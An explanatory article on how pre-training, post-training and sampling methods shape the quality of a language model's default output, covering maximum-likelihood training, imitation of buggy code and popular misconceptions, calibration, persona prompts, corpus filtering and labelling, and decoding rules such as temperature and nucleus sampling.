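# How pre-training and post-training shape the output standard a language model learns

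## What are pre-training, post-training and an output standard?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. During pre-training, they train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and papers until it predicts such text well. During post-training, they train it further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, comparisons and rewards until it answers questions and follows instructions the way they want.

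A model's output standard is the quality and kind of output it gives by default on a task, as opposed to what it could give. For example, the same model can write both good and bad code for the same request, and training changes how often it writes each.

### An answer is a draw

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer passage follows by multiplication, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, explains. For a passage of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ it is

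$$p(a) \cdot p(b \text{ after } a) \cdot p(c \text{ after } ab)$$

and each further token adds one more factor, its probability given everything before it. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and then gives another token 0.4 after it, the pair has a probability of 0.2. Carry the multiplication to the end of an answer, and every answer the model could give to a prompt has a probability, the absurd ones included.

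To produce an answer, the software around the model draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw. The answer is therefore one draw from a distribution over answers. The same prompt may produce a different answer next time, so a single answer is limited evidence of how the model behaves. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the distribution the model's policy.

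### The stages of training

In the usual order, the stages are these:

1. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token across a large corpus, and the result is a base model.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same next-token objective but switch to example prompts with chosen answers.
3. In preference tuning, they train the model towards answers that people, or a grading model, prefer to other answers.
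4. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and the developers reward the correct attempts.

Post-training means everything after pre-training. Despite its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of preference tuning, because its reward comes from a model of what people prefer rather than a program that checks the answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) summarizes the stages this way: fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. But fine-tuning can teach more than form. In the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, Lambert describes a fine-tuning stage of about a million examples that also lays the groundwork for mathematics and coding.

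Pre-training is much larger than the later stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" on higher-quality and more specialised text, then a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts for the smaller of the two Olmo models that reason at length before answering. For the larger one, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9 more.

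Post-training's share of computing time is growing, though. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 5% as much computing time as training its base model. The Olmo developers later extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 processors. This extension took longer than all of their original post-training, but it used a smaller part of the cluster.

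Not every model follows the list in order. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, had fine-tuning and preference tuning but no verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's developers fine-tuned briefly, ran reinforcement learning at scale, fine-tuned again on answers filtered from that run, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mix of checkable problems and preferences. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then training a single model to imitate all of them. One branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to verifiable rewards, which helps isolate what reinforcement learning does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial production as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

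The two phases have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of the material that post-training uses, so comparing it with its finished version doesn't separate the effects of raw web text from those of everything else.

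### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) includes an example from the base version of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", the model produced the layout of a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers, timestamps and a heading for one answer, but no causes of the war. The temperature was very low, so this was probably close to the model's most likely continuation.

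It would be easy to conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. A pair of outputs in Lambert points the other way. He gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on that base. Tülu 3 named George W. Bush, added his dates in office, and stopped. The base model also began with George W. Bush. Then it ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Both outputs contain the right answer, and only one of them is a good answer. (These are single examples which the author picked to make a point, so they show what can happen and nothing about how often.)

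A post-trained model still continues text. Developers wrap each message of a conversation in special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and the last of these tokens opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there as a base model continues from the top of a web page, but post-training has changed which continuations are likely.

An output standard therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling method. If a prompt shows a few solved problems before the question, a base model will often continue the pattern and solve the next one. The same model can look worse in an experiment that leaves out those examples.

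### Four answers to one request

Suppose someone asks a base model for a short piece of code, and its possible answers fall into four kinds. Each kind has a probability, and a judge gives each a score from 0 to 1. The numbers are made up.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Correct but clumsy | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
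| A common wrong answer | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Expected score | | | 0.32 |

The expected output of a model is what an ordinary single draw gives, and its quality is the average over draws, which is 0.32 here. "Expected" doesn't mean "most likely", and no answer in the table scores 0.32. The most likely kind of answer is the wrong one, which comes up half the time and scores 0.2. A user who asks once has a 30% chance of getting correct code.

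The model still gives the best answer in the table once in ten draws on average, so a user who draws ten answers has about a 65% chance of getting it at least once ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Picking it out from the other nine is a separate problem. A possible output, in this sense, is one that the model gives rarely but often enough to turn up within a stated number of draws. The definition needs that number because a model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, including a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Without a limit on the draws, "the model could write this" would be true of nearly everything.

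Somebody also had to decide that clumsy code is worth 0.6. An automatic test that only runs the code would give 1 to both clear and clumsy correct code and 0 to the rest, making the expected score 0.30. Unlike the table's scores, this test would give a model no more reward in training for clear code than for clumsy code.

### Usual, best and varied

The quality of a model's usual answer, the quality of the best answer it can reach, and the variety of its answers are three different things. People confuse them, and much of the disagreement about what post-training does comes from that. In the example, a model that always gave the clumsy correct answer would have an expected score of 0.6, nearly double the original, but it would never give the best answer, and all its answers would be of the same kind. A model that always gave the common wrong answer, or always gave the clear correct one, would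 have just as little variety, so variety alone is not a measure of quality.

Measurements on real models show the same separation. Karouzos and colleagues compared the smaller Olmo 3 base model with its post-trained versions, including Think, which writes out its reasoning first, and Instruct, which answers directly. They drew 16 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of the 16 right on average, against about 15 for Think. But every model they tested, including the base model, got at least one answer right on 94 to 97% of the problems. This suggests that post-training made the model reliable at something it could already do, rather than teaching it school mathematics, as single answers alone would imply. One caution is that a final number on an easy problem is sometimes right by luck.

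On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the ranking of two models even reverses with the number of attempts allowed. Think scores higher than Instruct on one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower when one success in 16 attempts is enough (95.7% to 98.2%). I would not draw strong conclusions from the 16-attempt gap.

The set has only 164 problems, so 2.5 points is about four of them. Karouzos and colleagues also warn that some of the set's material overlaps with the training data.

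Variety also changed separately from the other measures. Averaged over 15 tasks, the estimated number of really different answers in each set of 16 fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. Some of that drop is harmless because it comes from wrong answers disappearing.

As in the invented example, a real model's most common answer can be wrong. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When researchers took the most frequent of 16 answers as each model's final answer, every model did worse than when it gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers attribute this to the models confidently giving the misconception that the question was written to test.

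## Does pre-training teach a model to write average text?

A popular argument holds that language models write average text because developers train them to predict text, and most text is average. A professor's blog post, *What Quality of Language Will LLMs Converge On?* (2023), uses chess to make this argument. A program that always played the move a community of players was most likely to play would be better than most of those players, but it would probably lose to the best of them. A chess engine can search for the best move because checkmate defines winning. Writing has no such goal, so a text predictor can only choose the most likely text. The professor concludes that models will converge on the median writer as they improve.

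The premise is correct, since nothing in the pre-training objective rewards good writing. But the objective doesn't reward average writing either.

### What next-token prediction rewards

During pre-training, the training program keeps adjusting the model to make the token that really came next in the corpus more likely. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the objective out. For a document $x$ with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a model $q$, it is

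$$\log q(x) = \sum_j \log q(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

and training looks for the model that makes the total over all documents as large as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

Now take one prompt that occurs many times in the corpus. Let $p(y)$ be the share of those occurrences that continue with $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. Maximum likelihood then means making the cross-entropy, on the left below, as small as possible:

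$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The last term is the forward KL from the corpus to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q(y)$ equals $p(y)$ for every continuation. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same thing as minimising forward KL, and the ideal model gives each continuation exactly the share it has in the corpus. That includes the mistakes. A model that gave zero probability to an error in the corpus would have an infinite loss. (Reverse KL, which matters for post-training, punishes the opposite fault.)

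Suppose the corpus contains the four kinds of answer from the earlier coding example in the same proportions. Here are the cross-entropies of three possible models, using natural logarithms.

| Model | Clear | Clumsy | Common wrong | Irrelevant | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 1.22 |
| Mostly writes the best answer | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.11 |
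| Mostly writes the commonest answer | 1% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 2.32 |

Pre-training would push the second model back towards writing wrong code. It would also push the third model away from always writing the most likely kind of answer. The chess comparison fails here because the objective trains a model to give correct probabilities, and somebody then has to decide how to sample from them. A program that always plays the most likely move combines those probabilities with a separate sampling rule.

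### A mixture is not an average

Half of the writers in a corpus might spell a word "colour" and half "color". The ideal language model writes each spelling half the time. A model that predicts a number with the least squared error would output the mean of the numbers it had seen, but spellings have no mean. After writing "colour", the language model should also give "neighbour" a higher probability than "neighbor" later in the text, because people who write "colour" tend to write "neighbour" too.

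Part of the argument survives this. The average score of the ideal model's answers equals the average score of the corpus's continuations, 0.32 in the example, so its expected output really is average in that sense. But the average covers only text that would follow this particular prompt, and the prompt can narrow it a great deal. If $a$ stands for a kind of author and $c$ for the context so far, then

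$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\; p(y \mid a, c)$$

The weights $p(a \mid c)$ change with every line of context. Suppose half the programmers in a corpus are careful and put a bug in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 50%. Without context, the next function has a 30% chance of containing a bug. After three correct functions by the same person, that person is probably careful, and the chance falls to 16%. After three buggy ones, it rises to almost 50%. A model that predicts this corpus well has to reproduce these differences in bug rate, whether or not it contains a recognisable representation of the author.

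The professor's evidence doesn't test any of this. He had read essays by ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and found them clear, competent and always generic. But that version of GPT-4 had already been post-trained, so we can't tell from the essays whether pre-training or later training had this effect. A commenter under the post argued that further training had clearly moved ChatGPT off the median, because it is much less rude than the median of the forums in its training data.

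A better argument for mediocrity is that excellent text is rare. Forward KL weighs each error by how often the text occurs. If a kind of excellent answer makes up one in a thousand of the corpus's continuations, a model that gives it a tenth of its proper share adds only about 0.0014 to its loss. A real model has limited capacity and data, so it reduces its loss more by getting the common cases right. It also has less excellent text to learn from. It may therefore fall short of the corpus at the top end, even though an ideal model would not. Whether it does depends on how well it covers rare text, which we can't determine from the objective alone.

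### Buggy prompts and buggy code

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the example of the two kinds of programmer. They tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models further trained on code from GitHub, using 158 of the HumanEval programming problems. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. Before each test problem, they placed three correctly solved examples, three buggy ones, or none.

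Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The gap can grow even if larger models write better code in both conditions, as long as they improve more after correct examples. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones. The same model could therefore write to a higher or a lower standard, and three examples were enough to move it between them.

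Another possible explanation is that the model does worse on buggy prompts because they are unusual. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

Later experiments found larger effects, but they measured somewhat different things. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the fault inside the function that the model had to finish. They reversed one operator in the opening lines of a correct solution, for example turning a plus into a minus. CodeGen-2B, a two-billion-parameter code model, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the original lines and 3.1% when it continued the altered ones. It did better with no opening lines, passing 9.3% of the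 time, than with the altered ones. With real mistakes from programming contests, its pass rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

Some of this fall happens because the model has to continue a faulty opening and can't go back to repair it, not because of imitation. A good programmer under the same rule would also fail more often. When Dinh and colleagues had another program find and rewrite the suspicious line first, CodeGen-2B recovered to 24.9% on the reversed operators.

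In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce known bugs. They took 546 defects from the history of real Java projects, gave seven models the code before each faulty line, and compared the line each model wrote next with both the original bug and its later fix. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average, the models produced 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% matched the historical bug exactly, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%.

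GPT-4 and GPT-4o are post-trained models, so post-training did not remove whatever causes this. But the prompts didn't need to contain any bugs, and the faulty line may have been in the training data for years before somebody fixed it. Memorization of that line explains the exact matches better than a general inference about careless authors does. Guo and colleagues also scored each line by its similarity to the faulty and fixed versions instead of running it, so a correct line written differently could lose credit.

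A model can rate better code higher by one measure and still usually write the worse code, which makes its output harder to explain as simple copying. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) sorted bugs by whether the buggy code or its fix had been in the training data. Models produced the buggy version substantially more often than the fix in every category, and the gap was larger when they had seen only the bug. Yet a measure based on the lowest token probability in each version consistently favoured the fix. The researchers suggest that these bugs look natural because programmers wrote them and they got past testing.

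Training data is one of several causes of faults in a model's output. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on code models and found 12 recurring links between faults in the data and faults in the output. The review lists model design, alignment, prompting and decoding as other causes. It describes controlled attribution, meaning experiments that can trace a defect to its cause, as an open need.

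### Popular mistakes

A model can give a wrong answer because it learned the corpus badly or because it learned it well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example of the first kind, in which GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer errors like that. But a model that learns the corpus better should also repeat common falsehoods more often, because they have a high probability in the corpus. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods.

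TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health and law. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them. A person with internet access scored 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the true but unhelpful answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that smashing one brings seven years of bad luck.

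Lin and colleagues had chosen 437 of the questions partly because GPT-3 failed them, so the set could have exploited some other weakness of that model. They checked this in several ways:

- GPT-Neo/J, a family that they had not used to choose questions, showed the same trend. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.
- They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better.
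- Rewording the questions while keeping their meaning made little difference.

Their main test always took the most likely token, which tends to select the most common belief and hide less common ones. So they also measured how much probability the models gave to true and false reference answers. Larger models did worse on this too, and no model was significantly better than guessing. This is more direct evidence of imitation because it doesn't depend on which answer the model produced. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as "unwanted imitation".

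This test counts "I don't know" as truthful. Changing the prompt changed how often GPT-3 was truthful but made no significant difference to how often it was both truthful and informative. With the best prompt, 21% of its answers were both, compared with 87% of the person's. The prompts that raised truthfulness seem to have produced more evasive answers rather than more knowledgeable ones.

It is hard to say how much has changed since then. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which scored higher but still far below humans. The test is now a poor measure of current models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points to evidence that test material has leaked into training data, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the original grading model is no longer available. A comparison within one experiment avoids most of these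 problems, and the Olmo 3 result described earlier suggests that common misconceptions were still the top answers of some post-trained models in 2026.

### Calibration

Someone who says "70% sure" a hundred times and is right about seventy of those times is well calibrated. A language model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right.

Maximum likelihood rewards a model for matching the corpus's frequencies across similar contexts. Suppose that in some group of similar contexts the corpus continues with "yes" 60% of the time. The model's cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.673, when it gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and rises if the model is overconfident or underconfident. At 70%, for example, it is 0.696.

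But this makes the model calibrated about what text says, which can differ from what is true. If 80% of the passages on broken mirrors mention bad luck, the ideal model gives bad luck a probability of 80%. That matches the passages, even though breaking a mirror doesn't cause bad luck. On exam questions, the most likely answer in text is usually true, because printed answers to exam questions are mostly correct. TruthfulQA consists of questions where the likely answer in text is false.

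A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose that, given the model's best information, answer A to a question is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering A and B in those proportions scores $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ on average, while always answering A scores 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, which raises the model's average score but makes its probabilities worse estimates, because A is still right only 60% of the time.

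OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions. The pre-trained model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, and the post-trained model's matched it less well. This result comes from one model, and the size of the effect must depend on the reward and on how far training goes. It also covers only the probabilities of answer tokens. A post-trained model can also describe its confidence in words, which developers can train separately.

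### Asking for expert work

There is only weak evidence that telling a model it is an expert raises the standard of its output, though a user might hope it would if the context selects part of the mixture.

Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added personas to the system prompt, the instruction a chat model receives before the conversation. Across four model families and 2,410 factual questions, adding a persona didn't improve accuracy. Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results improved accuracy considerably, but methods for choosing one in advance often did no better than chance. Noise explains this pattern at least as well as hidden expertise does, because picking the best of many noisy attempts raises measured accuracy even if no persona helps.

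*Principled Personas* (2025) found somewhat more favourable results for personas. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in the question's field. Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22% of tasks when it played a very narrow specialist, twice as many as it improved on. Irrelevant personas often lowered performance in all the models.

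*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small, and the prompts mainly affected the manner of the answers. Personas did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. The graders were language models, which may favour long answers and professional vocabulary, so even the gains in those fields could partly come from sounding like an expert.

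Most of this evidence comes from chat models, whose post-training has already selected a character to answer in, so it is less informative about base models. The Codex experiment is a useful comparison for those. Three correct solutions in the prompt raised the standard, while an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The mixture account predicts roughly this result, because a prompt works as evidence about what kind of text comes next. Correct code is stronger evidence of a careful programmer than a sentence announcing an expert is of expert text, since people who write expert text seldom begin by announcing it.

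Even explicit context does not always determine how a model continues a text. *Inverse Scaling* also describes a test in which the prompt swaps the names of two built-in Python functions. Larger models did worse at continuing such code, apparently because the names' usual meanings in the corpus outweighed the new ones.

### Filtering the corpus

Developers can also change the mixture. If they removed all the irrelevant answers and half of the common wrong ones from the example, the remaining answers would be about 18% clear, 36% clumsy and 45% wrong. This would raise the ideal model's expected score from 0.32 to 0.49 without adding any new answers to the corpus.

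Real filters have drawbacks that the example leaves out. Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python that follows the official style guide. One of their five methods was filtering, in which they discarded documents that scored badly and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing the unwanted content. But for personal information and code style, it also moved the model furthest from GPT-3 or Codex, a distance they used as a rough sign of lost ability. Their other measures were less clear. On HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only one of the five methods that matched ordinary pre-training.

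Filtering for general quality helps less as the corpus gets cleaner. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on three web corpora, including RefinedWeb and DCLM, a subset of RefinedWeb selected by a quality classifier. DCLM gave better average results on ten tests than RefinedWeb. When they applied the same classifier again and kept the best 70% of DCLM, the average rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2 to 37.8, while those on a test of common sense fell from 64.8 to 62.9. They ran each setting once, so differences this small may be due to chance. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice, so they measure what a model can recognise rather than how well it writes.

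### Labelling good and bad text

Developers can instead keep the bad text and mark it as bad. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the corpus, based on its score, and trained on everything with the ordinary next-token objective. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. The model still learns from the bad text, but as text that follows a "bad" marker. In the formula above, the marker puts most of the weight on one group of authors.

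The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of its earlier level. The model kept its accuracy on a reading comprehension test, and its output lost only some of its variety. However, the labelled model solved fewer HumanEval coding problems than the unlabelled one. Prompts that another model wrote to provoke bad output still worked, though much less well than on an ordinary model.

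Using labels from the start worked better than adding them late in training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. A model with labels only for the second half of the data scored 0.0018, and one with labels only for the last tenth scored 0.0023. So it seems easier to keep a habit separate from the start than to remove it later, at least in models this small. The results are also limited because the same classifiers produced both the labels and the final scores, and because toxicity is much narrower than the quality of an argument.

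Labeling documents by quality requires someone or something to judge them, but a web crawl already records where each document came from. Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Their model of 1.6 billion parameters reached an average score of 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, while ordinary training needed 240 billion. The model trained with domain names was no better at predicting text, which suggests that the names helped it to use what it had learned.

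Changing only the web address also changed the model's score. On common-sense questions with no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9 after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 after the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. A cue in the prompt works much better if training has linked it to a kind of text. Suitable addresses raised the ten-test average by 0.5 points for the model trained with them, but by only 0.1 for an ordinary model.

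Training with labels can make a model worse at working out the source of text without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They built 32 grammars from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and labeled half of the training texts with some or all of the choices. They gave each model the start of a text without labels and counted how often it finished the text grammatically.

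| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | Three of five labels | All five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with most or all of the labels could barely identify the grammar. With longer prompts they caught up, and the model with three labels was slightly ahead. Higuchi and colleagues used invented grammars and, unlike Gao and colleagues, didn't end training with unlabelled text. Still, their result may help explain why source labels did well in Gao and colleagues' main tests, where each prompt included five solved examples. Those examples gave the model plenty of text from which to infer what kind of document it was continuing.

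## How does the sampling method change the quality of what comes out?

Changing the rule for choosing tokens can raise or lower the output standard without further training. Most rules in use sharpen the distribution, making likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This helps if the most likely answers are good, but in the earlier coding example the most common answer was wrong.

### Rules for choosing the next token

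Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. The other common rules still draw at random, but they change the probabilities first.

Temperature works on the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $u_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its new probability is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each ordinary probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

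Three other rules discard unlikely tokens and rescale the rest:

- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

Suppose the next token has four plausible candidates, A to D, and a thousand implausible ones share the remaining 10%.

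| Rule | A | B | C | D | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (temperature 1) | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 8% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 17% | 6% | 0% |

Top-k's weakness is that $k$ stays the same in every context. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, point out that some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two. A small $k$ makes the text bland when many words would fit, and a large $k$ lets in bad tokens when few would. They proposed nucleus sampling because its set of candidates grows and shrinks with the context. Min-p, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), instead drops tokens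 whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the top token has a probability of 90%, and 0.5% when it has 5%.

Discarding a token is more drastic than lowering its probability. If a good answer needs a token that the rule has discarded, no number of draws will produce that answer.

### Why the most probable text is often poor

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but nobody would expect to see it because there are so many mixed sequences. Similarly, ordinary writing uses a less likely word every so often. Those words carry much of the information, and the single most probable text has almost none of them.

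Holtzman and colleagues showed how badly this can turn out. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and generated 5,000 passages with each rule. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. Beam search, one of the rules in the table, keeps several partial texts and repeatedly extends the most probable ones.

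| Source of the text | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k (40) at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Unchanged probabilities | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, it became more likely to repeat that phrase again, which kept it in a loop. This held for nearly every phrase tested.

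Sampling from the model's unchanged probabilities avoided loops but produced incoherent text. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales invented an animal called the "umidauda". Each implausible token is unlikely to be picked, but if such tokens together hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The model then builds on that mistake. Nucleus sampling removes most of these tokens but still allows some less predictable ones, which is why the perplexity of its text came closest to that of human text.

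*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) found that human ratings of GPT-2 sentences rose with the sentences' probability up to a point and then fell. In the study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences of widely differing probability. Very improbable sentences were nonsense, and very probable ones tended to repeat the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were probable enough to lie beyond the point where ratings began to fall. Random sampling therefore seldom produces such sentences, whereas a search for the most probable text favors them.

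Researchers disagreed about the cause. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most predictable text will always be unnatural, and that larger models trained the same way were unlikely to fix this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective for giving repeats and frequent words too much probability. They penalized unwanted repetition during training and got less repetitive text even from greedy decoding and beam search, so training can reduce the problem. But the 0.22% in the table suggests that GPT-2's ordinary samples did not contain too many loops, at least by that measure, so the sampling rule must have caused much of the problem.

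Later models complicated both explanations. Looping became rarer as models grew and developers trained them on better instructions, but it returned in models that write out long reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from an American mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter one looped in 37%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because QwQ-32B, which is as large as the second model, looped in only 4%. A small model trained to imitate QwQ-32B looped in 30%, which suggests that imperfect imitation causes some of the looping.

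This is one reason greedy decoding is not the standard setting for such models. Their developers usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

Variety has no value in itself when a question has one right answer, unlike when a user asks for a story. Temperature acts on tokens, so its effect is easiest to see when each answer is a single token.

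The four kinds of code in the earlier example have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.01, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, which add up to 0.34. The common wrong answer now has a probability of 0.25/0.34, or about 74%. The expected score falls from 0.32 to about 0.25, and the chance of getting correct code falls from 30% to 15%.

Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and ten different wrong answers have 6% each. Squaring gives 0.16 for the right answer and 0.0036 for each wrong one, or 0.036 for all ten. After rescaling, the right answer's probability is about 82%, and at a temperature of 0.25 it is over 99%.

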